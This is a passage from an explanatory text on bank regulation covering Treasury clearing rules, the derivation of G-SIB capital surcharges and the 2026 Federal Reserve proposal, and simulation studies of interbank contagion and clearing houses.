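These replies are reasonable, but they depend on good management and supervision rather than on the shape of the network. A star is safer than a web of poorly collateralised debts if the clearing house sets its margins well, but if it sets them badly, that single mistake reaches everyone. The defences also conflict with each other, because higher margin makes the clearing house safer but leaves its members shorter of cash, and recovery plans take money from members that have just lost some. Clearing houses have since faced several tests, including a default at Nasdaq Clearing in 2018, the market turmoil of March 2020 and the nickel crisis of 2022.

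Some multilateral netting is possible without a hub. In portfolio compression, a group of banks cancels loops of debt among themselves while keeping each bank's net position the same, so A, B and C in the first example could tear up their contracts. In *Optimal Portfolio Compression for Priority-Proportional Clearing with Defaulting Costs*, Csáji, Mateiu and colleagues (2026) examined which loops to cancel to prevent the most failures. They proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also developed a method that finds the best answer and tested it on artificial and real networks. Earlier research they review found that compression can make contagion worse if fragile banks take part. *TradeMech* (2026) proposes another mechanism, which nets trades across a whole market without changing who is exposed to whom. Neither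 approach provides a shared fund to absorb a default.

### Treasury securities

American regulators are now extending mandatory clearing beyond derivatives to US government debt. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule on 13 December 2023. It applies to members of the clearing houses Fixed Income Clearing Corporation, CME Securities Clearing Corp. and ICE Clear Credit.

Members will have to clear repurchase agreements, or repos, and some ordinary purchases and sales, known as cash trades. In a repo, a firm sells Treasury securities and promises to buy them back, often the next day, for slightly more, which is in effect a loan secured by the securities. According to the SEC, the cash trades covered include those on a platform where the member stands between many buyers and sellers, and the member's trades with a registered broker or dealer. Most investors' purchases from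 a dealer therefore fall outside the rule.

The SEC expects members to clear cash trades from the end of 2026 and repos by 30 June 2027, according to its August statement in Markets Media's *SEC Updates on Work Toward Treasury Clearing* (2026).

Firms spent much of 2026 asking for exceptions. The rule already excluded some repos between companies in the same group, but a trade association told the SEC that the conditions were so narrow that the exclusion was almost useless. The association said large banks use these repos to manage cash internally and to let affiliates, including foreign ones, hold dollars in a safe form. In February, another association asked the SEC to exempt foreign members' trades with foreign counterparties. By late April the SEC had put both requests out for public comment, according to Commissioner Uyeda's *Update on SEC's Work Toward Implementing Treasury Clearing*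 (2026).

The SEC granted relief from the clearing requirement in stages. In June 2026 it exempted certain repos between private funds, such as hedge funds, and clearing subsidiaries the funds had set up. The subsidiary must clear all its other Treasury repos, according to freewritings.law's *SEC Provides a Path for Private Funds to Access Treasury Clearing* (2026), so the fund's borrowing still reaches a clearing house through the subsidiary.

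On 30 October the SEC went further and exempted certain repos between affiliates, and certain repos outside the United States, from the trades that members must clear, subject to conditions (SEC announcement reprinted by Newsfile, *SEC Issues Exemptive Relief from Treasury Clearing Requirements*, 2026; EconoTimes, *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos*, 2026). The foreign exemption has a cap that starts at 25 percent on 30 June 2027 and falls each year until it reaches 10 percent after 30 June 2030, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed, *The SEC Opened a Repo Clearing Exit*, 2026).

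The two October exemptions carry different risks. A repo between two parts of the same bank creates no debt to an outsider, so leaving it uncleared gives up little protection. A foreign bank's repo with a foreign client does create such a debt. If the client fails, the bank may be unable to meet its obligations to the American clearing house, and the other members could have to share a loss on a trade that was never cleared. A cap limits that risk without removing it. The cap is a structural rule, like the limits on large exposures, and regulators can enforce it by counting trades.

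Duffie and Zhu's analysis also applies here. Three clearing houses for the same securities will net less than one would, and a firm that owns Treasuries and has sold Treasury futures against them may hold the two positions at different clearing houses and have to post margin on each. In April 2026 the SEC let customers of some brokers offset Treasuries at one clearing house against Treasury futures at another when calculating margin, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Exemptive Order and Proposed Rule Change to Permit Customer Cross-Margining* (2026). This restores some of the netting lost to separate clearing houses, and it makes the two clearing houses depend more on each other.

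## Capital surcharges for systemically important banks

The G-SIB surcharge is meant to make the banks at the centre of the network less likely to fail, whereas exposure limits and clearing rules change the links between banks. The surcharge is a buffer of CET1 capital on top of the ordinary minimum. A bank that draws on it can stay open but faces restrictions on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses until it rebuilds its capital.

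In 2015 the Federal Reserve published the calculation behind its version of the surcharge. The calculation produces a surcharge for each bank without an estimate of how much damage that bank's failure would do.

### How the Basel score works

The Basel score measures how much harm a bank's failure would cause, however likely that failure is. A large, careful bank therefore scores higher than a small, reckless one. The score has five equally weighted categories. For each category, supervisors take one or more indicators from the bank's reported figures and divide each by the total for the world's largest banks. The result is in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 2 percent of that total on every indicator scores 200.

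The table shows the score of an invented bank.

| Category | What the indicators count | Bank's share of world total | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Everything the bank has lent, invested or promised to lend | 3% | 60 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued | 2.5% | 50 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of clients' securities, underwriting | 6% | 120, capped at 100 |
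| Complexity | Derivatives traded outside exchanges, securities held for trading or sale, assets that are hard to value | 3% | 60 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on and debts to people and firms abroad | 2% | 40 |
| Total | | | 310 |

Substitutability means how hard it would be for customers to replace a bank. A few banks dominate payments and safekeeping, and the Basel Committee added the cap because it found that this category was affecting their scores more than it had intended. Here the cap lowers the score from 330 to 310 and the surcharge from 2 percent to 1.5 percent.

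A bank becomes a G-SIB at 130 points. Scores from 130 to 229 carry a surcharge of 1 percent of risk-weighted assets, and each further 100 points adds half a percentage point, up to 2.5 percent for scores from 430 to 529. The next band carries a surcharge of 3.5 percent. The Committee keeps that band empty to discourage the largest banks from growing into it.

The score is a share of a world total, so it ranks banks against one another. If every large bank doubled its derivatives and its borrowing from other banks, no score would change, although the system would probably be more fragile.

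### Why the Committee did not use a contagion model

In its G-SIB framework, the Committee explained that it preferred indicators to models of systemic importance because the models were at an early stage, their results were not robust enough, and they might miss some of the ways a bank matters to the financial system.

Network research supports that caution. In 2011 supervisors did not have the data on debts between banks that a contagion model needs, and the ranking of banks might have depended on which shock they simulated. Two supervisors who calculate an indicator score from the same figures get the same result. A bank can also work out in advance how much another $100 billion of derivatives would add to its score.

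The weights are not based on evidence. Equal weights are a natural choice when nobody knows which category matters most, but they still affect how banks rank. Adding the categories together is also a choice, and it ignores the possibility that a bank's size may make its connections more dangerous. Researchers have since calculated what the surcharges would be if they were based on network measures.

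### The second American method

American G-SIBs calculate two scores and must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. Method 1 is essentially the Basel score. Method 2 replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money a bank borrows for short periods from financial firms and other large lenders rather than ordinary depositors. These lenders can withdraw their money within days and force the bank into fire sales. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015) refers to the "particularly strong contagion effects" that this funding is believed to have.

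To get the funding score, a bank divides its short-term wholesale funding, weighted by how easily lenders could withdraw it, by its risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. A bank with $300 billion of weighted funding and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets scores 105. If its risk-weighted assets grow to $1.5 trillion while its funding stays the same, the score drops to 70. A bank can lower this part of its score by adding risky assets.

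Method 2 also handles growth differently. For the other four categories, it multiplies the bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients, while method 1 divides them by a world total that changes every year. Suppose a bank scores 600 under method 2, with 480 of those points coming from the four categories. If every bank in the world grows by 20 percent, this bank's method 1 score does not change. Its method 2 score rises to 696, and its surcharge goes from 3 to 3.5 percent, even if the growth was only inflation.

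*JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed's G-Sib scoring* (Migliorato, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the American method gave JPMorgan Chase double the Basel surcharge. A year later, six American banks faced higher surcharges under the American method than under Basel, and the gap was the widest on record (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*).

### From equal expected damage to a formula

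The Federal Reserve acknowledged that there was no single widely accepted way to convert a bank's score into an amount of capital. It considered several approaches and chose one it called the expected impact framework. It mainly wanted to make large banks less likely to fail. It also hoped that a surcharge would encourage them to shrink and would offset the cheaper funding they get when lenders expect a rescue.

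The framework compares a G-SIB with a "reference bank", a large bank that falls just short of being a G-SIB. A bank's expected damage is its probability of failure multiplied by its systemic loss given default, which is the harm its failure would do to the whole financial system. The surcharge should make the expected damage the same for both banks. If the G-SIB's failure would do twice as much harm as the reference bank's, the G-SIB must be half as likely to fail.

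The next step is to work out how much capital it takes to halve the chance of failure. The Federal Reserve collected the yearly profits and losses of the 50 largest American bank holding companies from 1987 to 2014, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. It looked at the worst 5 percent of results and fitted a curve to them:

y = 2.18 × ln(x) − 4.36

Here y is the return that x percent of results fell below. When x = 1, the logarithm is zero, so in 1 percent of cases a bank lost more than 4.36 percent of its risk-weighted assets in a year.

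If a bank fails when its capital ratio k drops to some level f, its yearly chance of failure, in percent, is

p(k) = exp( (f + 4.36 − k) / 2.18 )

Each extra percentage point of capital cuts this chance by the same proportion wherever the bank starts, and about 1.5 points cut it in half. Writing D for the damage a G-SIB's failure would do, D₀ for the damage from the reference bank, and s for the surcharge, equal expected damage means

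D × p(k + s) = D₀ × p(k)

When p is written out, both f and k cancel, which leaves

s = 2.18 × ln( D / D₀ )

The Federal Reserve used each bank's score as its measure of damage. JPMorgan's estimated scores in 2015 were 473 under method 1 and 857 under method 2, and the reference scores were 130 and 100:

- Method 1: 473 / 130 is about 3.64, the logarithm of that is 1.29, and the surcharge is about 2.8 percent. The band for 473 is 2.5 percent.
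- Method 2: 857 / 100 is 8.57, the logarithm of that is 2.15, and the surcharge is about 4.7 percent. The band for 857 is 4.5 percent, and since this is the higher of the two, it is the one that applied.

To illustrate the second figure, suppose the reference bank's capital is 7 percentage points above the level at which it would fail. Its yearly chance of failure is then about 0.3 percent, or one failure in 340 years. JPMorgan, with 4.7 points more, has a yearly chance of about 0.035 percent, or one failure in 2,900 years. Multiplying each bank's chance of failure by its score gives 30 for both.

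### The judgements inside the formula

The formula assumes that harm is proportional to a bank's score. The Federal Reserve thought harm probably rises faster than the score. For example, a bank that dumps a larger portfolio pushes prices down further, and there seemed to be no component of the score for which harm rises more slowly. The Federal Reserve kept the proportional assumption, accepting that it probably made the surcharges too low. Simulations by Arinaminpathy and colleagues also suggest that harm rises faster than the score.

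The choice of reference bank mattered most in the derivation. The Federal Reserve considered a bank with $50 billion in assets, a bank with $250 billion, the highest-scoring American bank that was not a G-SIB, and a hypothetical bank on the border between G-SIBs and other banks. It chose the hypothetical bank, reasoning that a lower reference score would leave some ordinary banks with more expected damage than the G-SIBs.

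The Federal Reserve still had to choose a reference score to mark the border between G-SIBs and other banks. Under method 1, the lowest-scoring G-SIB had 146 points and the next bank had 51, so any number in between would have separated them. The Federal Reserve picked 130, near the top of the gap, to match the Basel cut-off. Under method 2, the gap ran from 85 to 213, and it picked 100, near the bottom, citing its legal duty to protect American financial stability and the danger of short-term funding. It acknowledged that this would make method 2 stricter. The surcharge derived for JPMorgan under method 1 is close to the Basel surcharge partly because the derivation uses the Basel cut-off. A reference score of 51 would have given JPMorgan a surcharge of 4.9 percent instead of 2.8 percent.

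The loss data could make the surcharge either too high or too low. New capital and liquidity rules probably make large losses rarer than they were between 1987 and 2014, which would justify a lower surcharge. But government rescues during those years reduced the recorded losses, which would justify a higher one. The Federal Reserve said it could not rigorously measure either effect and assumed they roughly cancelled out. The data also left out the final losses of failed banks, because banks drop out of the records when they fail.

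Even without those errors, the slope of 2.18 is an estimate, with a 99 percent confidence interval that the Federal Reserve put at roughly 1.9 to 2.4. The uncertainty is greatest for the rarest losses, which are the ones that would bring down a bank with a large surcharge. The curve is based on results only down to the worst 0.1 percent, so the 0.035 percent in the JPMorgan example is an extrapolation.

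The formula also assumes that a bank's losses don't depend on its capital ratio, so it doesn't account for banks that respond to a higher requirement by choosing riskier assets. It also assumes that banks fail only by running out of capital, but Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023 after a run by its depositors, while its capital was still above the required level.

The next table recalculates JPMorgan's method 2 surcharge with one assumption changed at a time.

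| Assumption | Surcharge |
|---|---|
| As the Federal Reserve chose | 4.7% |
| Reference bank at the top of the gap (score 213) | 3.0% |
| Reference bank is the highest-scoring bank that was not a G-SIB (85) | 5.0% |
| Reference bank has $250 billion in assets (60) | 5.8% |
| Reference bank has $50 billion in assets (37) | 6.9% |
| A bank with twice the score does 2.3 times the damage | 5.6% |
| Slope anywhere in its 99 percent confidence interval | 4.1% to 5.3% |

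A reasonable official could have defended 3 percent or nearly 7. The confidence interval covers only statistical uncertainty, which accounts for a fairly small part of that range.

The Federal Reserve set the surcharge using data on how much banks lose, but none on how much a bank's failure harms everyone else. The formula uses only the ratio of a bank's score to the reference score, and a score of 857 does not represent a dollar amount. If every bank's failure were ten times as harmful as officials believed, the surcharges would be the same. The formula shows how much safer a very large bank has to be for its expected damage to the public to be no greater than that of a bank on the border of systemic importance. It can't show that the surcharge is worth its cost, or that the ordinary capital requirement underneath it is high enough.

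### From the formula to the bands

Both American methods use bands 100 points wide, starting at 130. Under method 2, each band adds half a percentage point to the surcharge, with no upper limit. The Federal Reserve's 2015 estimates for the eight American G-SIBs were as follows.

| Bank | Method 2 score | Formula | Range from the confidence interval | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 857 | 4.7% | 4.1–5.3% | 4.5% |
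| Citigroup | 714 | 4.3% | 3.7–4.8% | 3.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | 585 | 3.9% | 3.4–4.3% | 3.0% |
| Bank of America | 559 | 3.8% | 3.3–4.2% | 3.0% |
| Morgan Stanley | 545 | 3.7% | 3.2–4.2% | 3.0% |
| Wells Fargo | 352 | 2.7% | 2.4–3.1% | 2.0% |
| State Street | 275 | 2.2% | 1.9–2.5% | 1.5% |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 213 | 1.6% | 1.4–1.9% | 1.0% |

The Federal Reserve said the surcharge bands fell at the lower end of the ranges its analysis suggested. For seven of the eight banks, the band is below the range. The exception is JPMorgan, the well-known example, which makes the rule look closer to the Fed's analysis than it was for the other banks.

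JPMorgan fits better because the surcharge rises in a straight line across the bands but not in the formula. In the formula, raising a score from 200 to 300 adds about 0.9 percentage points of capital, while raising it from 800 to 900 adds less than 0.3. Bands that followed the formula would get wider as scores rose, so the largest banks could grow a great deal without needing more capital. The Federal Reserve rejected this, mainly because the evidence on very large losses was thinnest where the formula was most lenient. It also thought equal bands were simpler and would spare smaller G-SIBs from frequent changes. Above a score of about 1,000, the bands require more capital than the formula does.

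The Federal Reserve set the minimum surcharge for American G-SIBs at 1 percent. It left out a 0.5 percent band because it didn't think so small a surcharge was worth the fixed costs of imposing it.

### The 2026 proposal

In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed changing method 2. Bowman (2026), its vice chair for supervision, had told the Senate in February that the Board was considering changes to all four pillars of its capital rules for large banks: the surcharge, the stress tests, the leverage ratio and the Basel III framework. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) records the opening statement at the Board's 19 March meeting, which was that the post-crisis rules had made banks much more resilient but that some of the rules "may warrant recalibration" after almost two decades.

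The proposal, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), has five main parts:

- It divides the fixed coefficients by 1.2, to reflect changes in the economy and the financial system.
- It then lowers the coefficients each year in line with economic growth and inflation.
- It measures short-term wholesale funding in dollars, without dividing by risk-weighted assets, and sets its weight at about 20 percent of the total score.
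- It replaces some year-end figures with averages over the year.
- It makes the bands narrower, so that the surcharge moves in smaller steps.

It would also redefine several indicators, including how banks count exchange-traded funds and cross-border derivatives.

Under the 2015 framework, multiplying every score by the same number makes no difference if the reference score is multiplied by it too. Dividing the G-SIBs' scores by 1.2 without changing the scale is equivalent to raising the reference score from 100 to 120, which lowers every surcharge by 0.4 percentage points under the formula. Because the surcharge bands rise linearly, they would instead give banks with higher scores a larger cut. If the divisor applied to a bank's whole score, a bank at 857 would lose 143 points, lowering its surcharge by about 0.7 percentage points, while a bank at 300 would lose 50 points, lowering its surcharge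 by about 0.25 percentage points.

Supporters of the cut and the indexing argue that a bank does not become more dangerous to the economy by growing at the same pace. Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investment newsletter, describes the banks' complaint that the surcharge penalised them "simply for growing alongside U.S. nominal GDP". Industry groups also say the capital rules restrict finance for the rest of the economy. The American Bankers Association, the Financial Services Forum and 14 other business groups asked for "common sense adjustments" to the surcharge and other requirements, according to the ABA Banking Journal. They can also point to the widening gap between American and Basel surcharges.

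The growth argument is sound within limits. A bank's score would still rise if it grew faster than the economy. This is an advantage over the Basel method, under which a bank's score stays the same if all its rivals grow as fast. The one-off cut is also smaller than growth alone would justify, since American output in current dollars has risen by much more than a fifth since 2015.

But the argument depends on the 2015 surcharges having been right, and the Federal Reserve's own paper gives critics of the cut grounds to dispute that. The paper says its assumption about damage probably made the surcharges too low, and the Federal Reserve set most of the bands below the range that the formula gave. If the surcharges started too low, ten years of inflation may have moved them closer to the right level. The proposal also comes with changes to the rest of the capital rules, so judging it alone may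 understate how much the largest banks could reduce their capital.

JPMorgan and Bank of America raised concerns about removing risk-weighted assets from the calculation of the new funding measure, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the change, according to Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*. A hypothetical example suggests why. One bank has $300 billion of weighted short-term funding and $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets, and another has $200 billion and $500 billion. The first scores 70 and the second 140 under the current measure, but the first would score 1.5 times as high as the second if the measure used dollar amounts. If contagion comes from the quantity of assets that banks have to sell when lenders leave, the dollar amount is the better measure. Using it also removes the reward for adding risky assets.

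Averaging and narrower bands are less contentious. A bank with 729 points has a surcharge of 3.5 percent, and a bank with 730 has one of 4 percent. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that one point raises required capital by $5 billion. Because several indicators use only the 31 December figure, a bank near a boundary has a strong reason to shrink for a few days at the end of the year, which is known as window dressing. A bank that held $1 trillion of derivatives for eleven months and $800 billion in December would report $800 billion under the current rule and about $983 billion under monthly averaging. The Federal Reserve proposed averages and smaller steps in 2023, when it was trying to raise capital requirements, and it is now withdrawing that version.

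The comment period on the new proposal closed on 18 June. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the surcharge framework shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Gayed reports that the Board has scheduled its vote on the final rule for 10 December 2026. American G-SIBs remain under the 2015 method until a new rule takes effect.

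## Simulations on real exposure data and laboratory experiments

Regulators chose the exposure limits and the surcharges without simulating how losses would spread through an actual network of banks. Several central banks have records of which banks owe money to which. Economists have used those records, or estimates made from balance sheets, to simulate bank failures and compare rules.

### Why the early simulations found little contagion

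In most early simulations, the researcher assumed that one bank failed, wrote off a fixed share of what it owed, and counted any bank whose losses exceeded its capital as another failure. The researcher then wrote off those banks' debts in the same way and continued until no more banks failed. Repeating this for every bank in a country showed which failures would spread, and how far.

Upper (2011) reviewed more than 15 of these studies in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* and found that contagion through interbank loans was unlikely but could destroy a sizeable part of the banking system. *Calibrating limits for large interbank exposures from a system-wide perspective*, a study of Mexican banks by Batiz-Zuk, López-Gallo and colleagues, lists some of the worst cases, in which contagion reached 7 percent of banking assets in the Netherlands, 13 percent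 in Russia, 16 percent in Italy and the United Kingdom, and 20 percent in Belgium.

These figures are rough. Few countries had complete records of loans between banks, so many researchers assumed that each bank spread its lending as evenly as its balance sheet allowed. Upper expected this assumption to make contagion look rarer than it is, and more severe when it occurs. Results from the same data also vary widely with the assumptions. In one German study, the worst case fell from 76 percent of banking assets to under 10 percent when the researchers assumed that banks could net what they owed each other.

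If defaults on interbank loans rarely spread, a limit on those loans prevents little contagion. Defenders of limits can reply, as Hüser does, that rescues may have prevented such defaults. Upper cites a study in which almost three quarters of 104 bank failures involved some kind of bailout. The simulations also leave out fire sales, runs by lenders and fear. Batiz-Zuk and colleagues describe a study of Russian banks in which the simulated losses matched those of the 1998 crisis only when the researchers let lenders run on banks that had suffered losses.

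The reply about fire sales and runs shows that contagion matters, but not that exposure limits would reduce it. Upper notes that limits on interbank positions would do little about the other channels. Runs caused by fear are the exception, because people withdraw their money from banks that they think have lent to the one that failed. Upper cites evidence from India, where a cooperative bank's failure led to larger runs at the banks with larger exposures to it. Smaller exposures would presumably have meant smaller runs, even if the losses themselves had not endangered any other bank.

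### Tighter limits in Mexico

Batiz-Zuk and colleagues, three of whom worked on financial stability at Mexico's central bank, had unusually good data. They used daily figures from 2008 to 2012 on the exposures that all 40 Mexican banks reported having to one another, including securities and derivatives. Mexico let a bank lend up to 100 percent of its Tier 1 capital to any other bank, so the researchers could test much tighter limits.

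They made each bank fail in turn, assumed that its creditors recovered nothing, and counted a bank as failed once its capital ratio fell below 8 percent. On the worst day in the five years, 5 of the 40 failures spread. One of them caused one of the seven largest banks to fail, and the banks that failed through contagion held 18 percent of the system's assets. With a limit of 25 percent of Tier 1 capital, no failure spread.

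That result depends heavily on the banks' capital, which averaged almost 16 percent of risk-weighted assets. The researchers therefore ran the test again with every bank's ratio cut to 10.5 percent, the Basel minimum plus a standard buffer. The 25 percent limit no longer stopped contagion. The table shows why, using a bank that starts at 10.5 percent, with all of its capital in Tier 1, and loses exposures that are exactly at the limit.

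| Limit, as a share of Tier 1 capital | Capital ratio after one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.9% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| 15% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 7.4% |

At 25 percent, a single failure pushes the bank just below 8 percent. At 20 or 15 percent it takes two failures, and at 10 percent it takes three.

The researchers also had to decide what banks would do with money they could no longer lend to their usual borrowers, a question most of the stylized models leave out. They simulated three cases, in which banks left the excess at the central bank, lent it to their other regular counterparties as far as the limit allowed, or lent it to anyone with room under the limit. The next table shows the share of banking assets that contagion destroyed in the weakened system in the first and third cases.

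| Rule | Excess stays at the central bank | Excess goes to any bank with room |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for all banks | 27% | 44% |
| 20% between the seven largest, 25% for the rest | about 2% | 44% |
| 15% between the seven largest, 25% for the rest | about 2% | 19% |
| 10% between the seven largest, 25% for the rest | about 2% | 44% |
| 10% for all banks | 0% | 0% |

When banks lent only to their regular counterparties, a tighter limit on lending between the largest banks still kept the damage to about 5 percent. Tightening only the limit on small banks' lending to large ones did not contain contagion. These results support the Basel Committee's decision to set a lower limit between G-SIBs than for other pairs of banks.

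The results in the last column are less reassuring. When banks lent the excess wherever they could, the number of links under the 25 percent limit rose from 263 to 902. Large banks made many new loans to small ones, and several small banks failing together could bring down a large one. Under the limit between large banks, the damage fell and rose again as the limit tightened, with turning points near 17 and 11 percent. The 15 percent limit did better only because one large bank narrowly survived, so this result does not support Basel's 15 percent.

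A 10 percent limit for every bank stopped contagion whatever the banks did, but it would also have reduced lending among small banks. Small banks got about 80 percent of their interbank funding from one another, and even a 25 percent limit would have cut that to about 55 percent. Batiz-Zuk and colleagues suggested exempting small banks from the tighter limits. They did not estimate the economic cost of the lost funding.

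### When banks choose their own links

Batiz-Zuk and colleagues assumed how banks would respond to a limit, while Coen and Coen (2020), in *A structural model of interbank network formation and contagion*, estimated the response from Bank of England surveys. In these surveys, 18 global banks reported their exposures to their most important banking counterparties between 2012 and 2018.

In the model, a bank earns a return by lending to or trading with another bank, but the exposure may make it riskier, which raises its own funding costs. Each bank considers this effect on itself but ignores much of the extra risk it passes on to others. Some links are also more dangerous than others of the same size, mainly because the two banks tend to get into trouble at the same time. The riskiest links were 50 percent riskier than the safest.

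Contagion accounted for 9.8 percent of the average bank's risk of default. Coen and Coen calculated that an ideal planner could lower average default risk by about 4 percent without reducing the benefits of trade between banks, or raise those benefits by about 13 percent without adding risk. These modest gains are the most any rule could achieve in the model, not the measured effects of an actual rule.

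They compared four kinds of rule:

- A cap on each exposure, like the Basel limit, did little to reduce average default risk, because banks moved their business to counterparties that were still under the cap. It was also costly, since large exposures tended to be between pairs of banks whose links were relatively safe.
- A cap on the total of a bank's exposures to other banks worked better. Banks could not escape it by switching counterparties, and they cut their riskier links by more.
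- A general increase in capital requirements reduced default risk but also reduced the benefits of trade.
- Capital requirements that varied with the riskiness of each link reduced risk at a lower cost.

The result favoring a cap on the total is the most useful of these for regulators. The Basel standard has no such cap, and a supervisor could enforce one by adding up figures that banks already report. The last proposal would be much harder to apply, because somebody would have to estimate how risky each link is and defend the estimates against objections from the banks concerned.

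The result on individual caps is weaker evidence against the Basel limit than it seems, because Coen and Coen judged rules by their effect on banks' average default risk. The Basel Committee wanted to keep one sudden failure from endangering a bank's survival. Such events are rare and may hardly affect the average. The Mexican study tested them directly and found a large effect. Both studies agree that banks shift their lending when a limit binds, and that this can undo much of the benefit.

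They also looked at how to identify the most dangerous banks. A standard measure of network importance ranked one bank first in their sample, but fifth after they adjusted for how risky each link was. The interbank network lowered default risk when banks were doing well, because exposures can hedge other risks, and raised it when banks were doing badly.

### Taxing loans by their place in the network

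*Basel III capital surcharges for G-SIBs fail to control systemic risk* (Poledna, Bochmann and Thurner, 2016) compares the Basel surcharges with a tax designed to change the links between banks. It uses a computer model rather than real exposure data. In the model, households, firms and banks follow fixed rules, and banks that are short of cash borrow from other banks.

The tax applies to each loan between banks and depends on how much the loan adds to the system's expected loss. To calculate that loss, the central bank multiplies each bank's probability of default by the share of the network's value that its default would affect, as measured by DebtRank. It then adds up the results and multiplies by the network's total value. Suppose the network's total value is $1,000 million and a bank with a 1 percent chance of default wants to borrow. Borrowing from a lender at the centre would raise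 the share at risk from 10 to 15 percent, which adds $0.5 million to the expected loss. Borrowing from a lender at the edge would raise it to 11 percent and add $0.1 million. The lower tax on the second loan gives the borrower a reason to choose it.

In the simulations, the Basel surcharges barely changed the losses, and cascades of up to 20 banks still occurred. With the tax, large cascades almost disappeared, and banks lent each other about as much as before. Doubling or tripling the surcharges reduced losses, but lending between banks fell by roughly the same proportion, and more firms went bankrupt together because banks short of capital cut their loans.

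Poledna and colleagues also tested the score behind the surcharges. A score that counted only what a bank owes to other banks did better than the Basel mix. A score that counted only what other banks owe to it did worse, making medium-sized losses more common without preventing large ones. As the example of Bank A shows, a bank's creditors lose money when it fails. Capital set by a bank's loans to others instead protects that bank.

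Two of the researchers had helped design the tax, and the test's assumptions favor it. The central bank in the model knows every loan and every bank's probability of default, while real supervisors rarely know either. The model also has no derivatives or foreign business, so it leaves out two of the five Basel categories. The comparison is good evidence that a rule aimed at links can work better than one aimed at capital when the regulator has perfect information, but much weaker evidence that Basel surcharges fail in practice. The tax is also no longer a structural rule, because the authorities must forecast losses to calculate it.

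### Losses passing through clearing houses

Data on derivatives are poorer than data on loans. Heath, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *CCPs and Network Stability in OTC Derivatives Markets*, knew the total derivatives positions of 41 large banks at the end of 2012, but not who had traded with whom. They estimated the positions between each pair of banks with an algorithm that assumed 16 core banks all dealt with one another and the rest had fewer links. They compared four ways of clearing the same trades. In one, partial central clearing, banks centrally cleared 75 percent of interest rate derivatives, half of credit derivatives and 15 to 20 percent of the rest.

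| Clearing arrangement | Initial margin | Default funds | Exposure left uncovered after a severe price move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, five clearing houses | 942 | 7 | 149 |
| Partial, one clearing house | 930 | 4 | 133 |
| Everything, five clearing houses | 122 | 21 | 136 |
| Everything, one clearing house | 81 | 12 | 77 |

Clearing all trades cut the collateral banks needed by almost nine tenths. Part of the reduction came from netting and part from a rule that margin must cover ten days of price moves on uncleared trades, compared with five on cleared ones. Exposure not covered by collateral hardly changed unless all trades also went through a single clearing house, in line with Duffie and Zhu's result about splitting clearing among several clearing houses.

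Heath and colleagues found that clearing houses were the institutions most exposed to the failure of others, but not among the main sources of contagion. A clearing house that held enough resources to survive the failure of its two largest members, and spread any further loss widely, contained the damage even in very extreme markets. Markose, Giansante and Rais Shaghaghi, two of whom had worked on those simulations, gave a less reassuring account of them in *A systemic risk assessment of OTC derivatives reforms* (2017). They pointed out that collateral and default fund payments tied up more than 87 percent of some banks' liquid assets, and that the default funds ran out in the harshest test. Both findings can hold because collateral can contain credit losses and still leave banks short of cash.

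Markose and colleagues then repeated the exercise with 2015 data on 40 banks. For each pair of institutions, they divided the uncovered exposure by the capital or default fund that would have to absorb it. They used the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix to estimate the share of the system's buffers a cascade could destroy. This estimate fell from 16.3 percent in 2012 to 14.8 percent in 2015.

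This improvement can't be credited to the clearing mandate, because the researchers assumed the same cleared share of each product in both years. It came mainly from a fall of about a third in the market value of the banks' derivatives liabilities. The researchers called the 2015 network unstable because the index was above 10 percent, the most they thought an institution should lose on derivatives alone. With a threshold of 15 percent, the same network would have counted as stable. They chose a low threshold because simulations often count only part of a bank's business but let it use all of its capital to absorb the losses, which makes contagion look rarer than it is. But the choice strongly affects their recommendation that clearing houses hold $16 billion more of their own money, compared with default funds of less than $11 billion.

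Regulators require a clearing house to be able to survive the failure of its two biggest members. In *What do central counterparties default funds really cover*, Poce, Cimini and colleagues (2016), a group that included staff of the Italian clearing house CC&G, tested whether this is enough. They used balance sheets to reconstruct the loans among members of CC&G's bond-clearing service, then simulated the failure of the two members with the largest exposures, with losses spreading through unpaid loans and forced sales. By the end, the failed members' uncovered exposure was about €3.2 billion, compared with a default fund of about €3.5 billion. The first two failures used up about half of the fund, which CC&G had sized for four failures, so a fund sized for only two would have run out. The actual fund did fall short, by up to 18 percent, under assumptions about losses and fire sales that the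 researchers thought unrealistic.

Since CC&G's staff took part, the finding that its own fund was large enough deserves some caution. The finding against the two-member standard is more convincing because it does not favor the industry. Research on artificial networks has produced similar results. *Systemic Risk and Centralized Clearing of OTC derivatives* (Borovkova and Lalaoui El Mouttalibi, 2013) found that a clearing house made a network of similar firms safer. In networks with a few large hubs, it reduced total losses but caused more small firms to fail.

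### People in place of simulated banks

In all these studies, the banks follow rules written by researchers, whereas in a laboratory experiment people make the decisions for real money and the researcher controls the network. *Financial Contagion in the Laboratory* (Duffy, Karadimitropoulou and Parravano, 2019) used the banks from Allen and Gale's model, with participants as depositors who decided whether to withdraw after a shock to the banking system. Contagion was significantly less likely in a complete network than in an incomplete one, as the theory predicts for small shocks. The experiment doesn't show what happens under very large shocks, for which the models rank the complete network among the worst.

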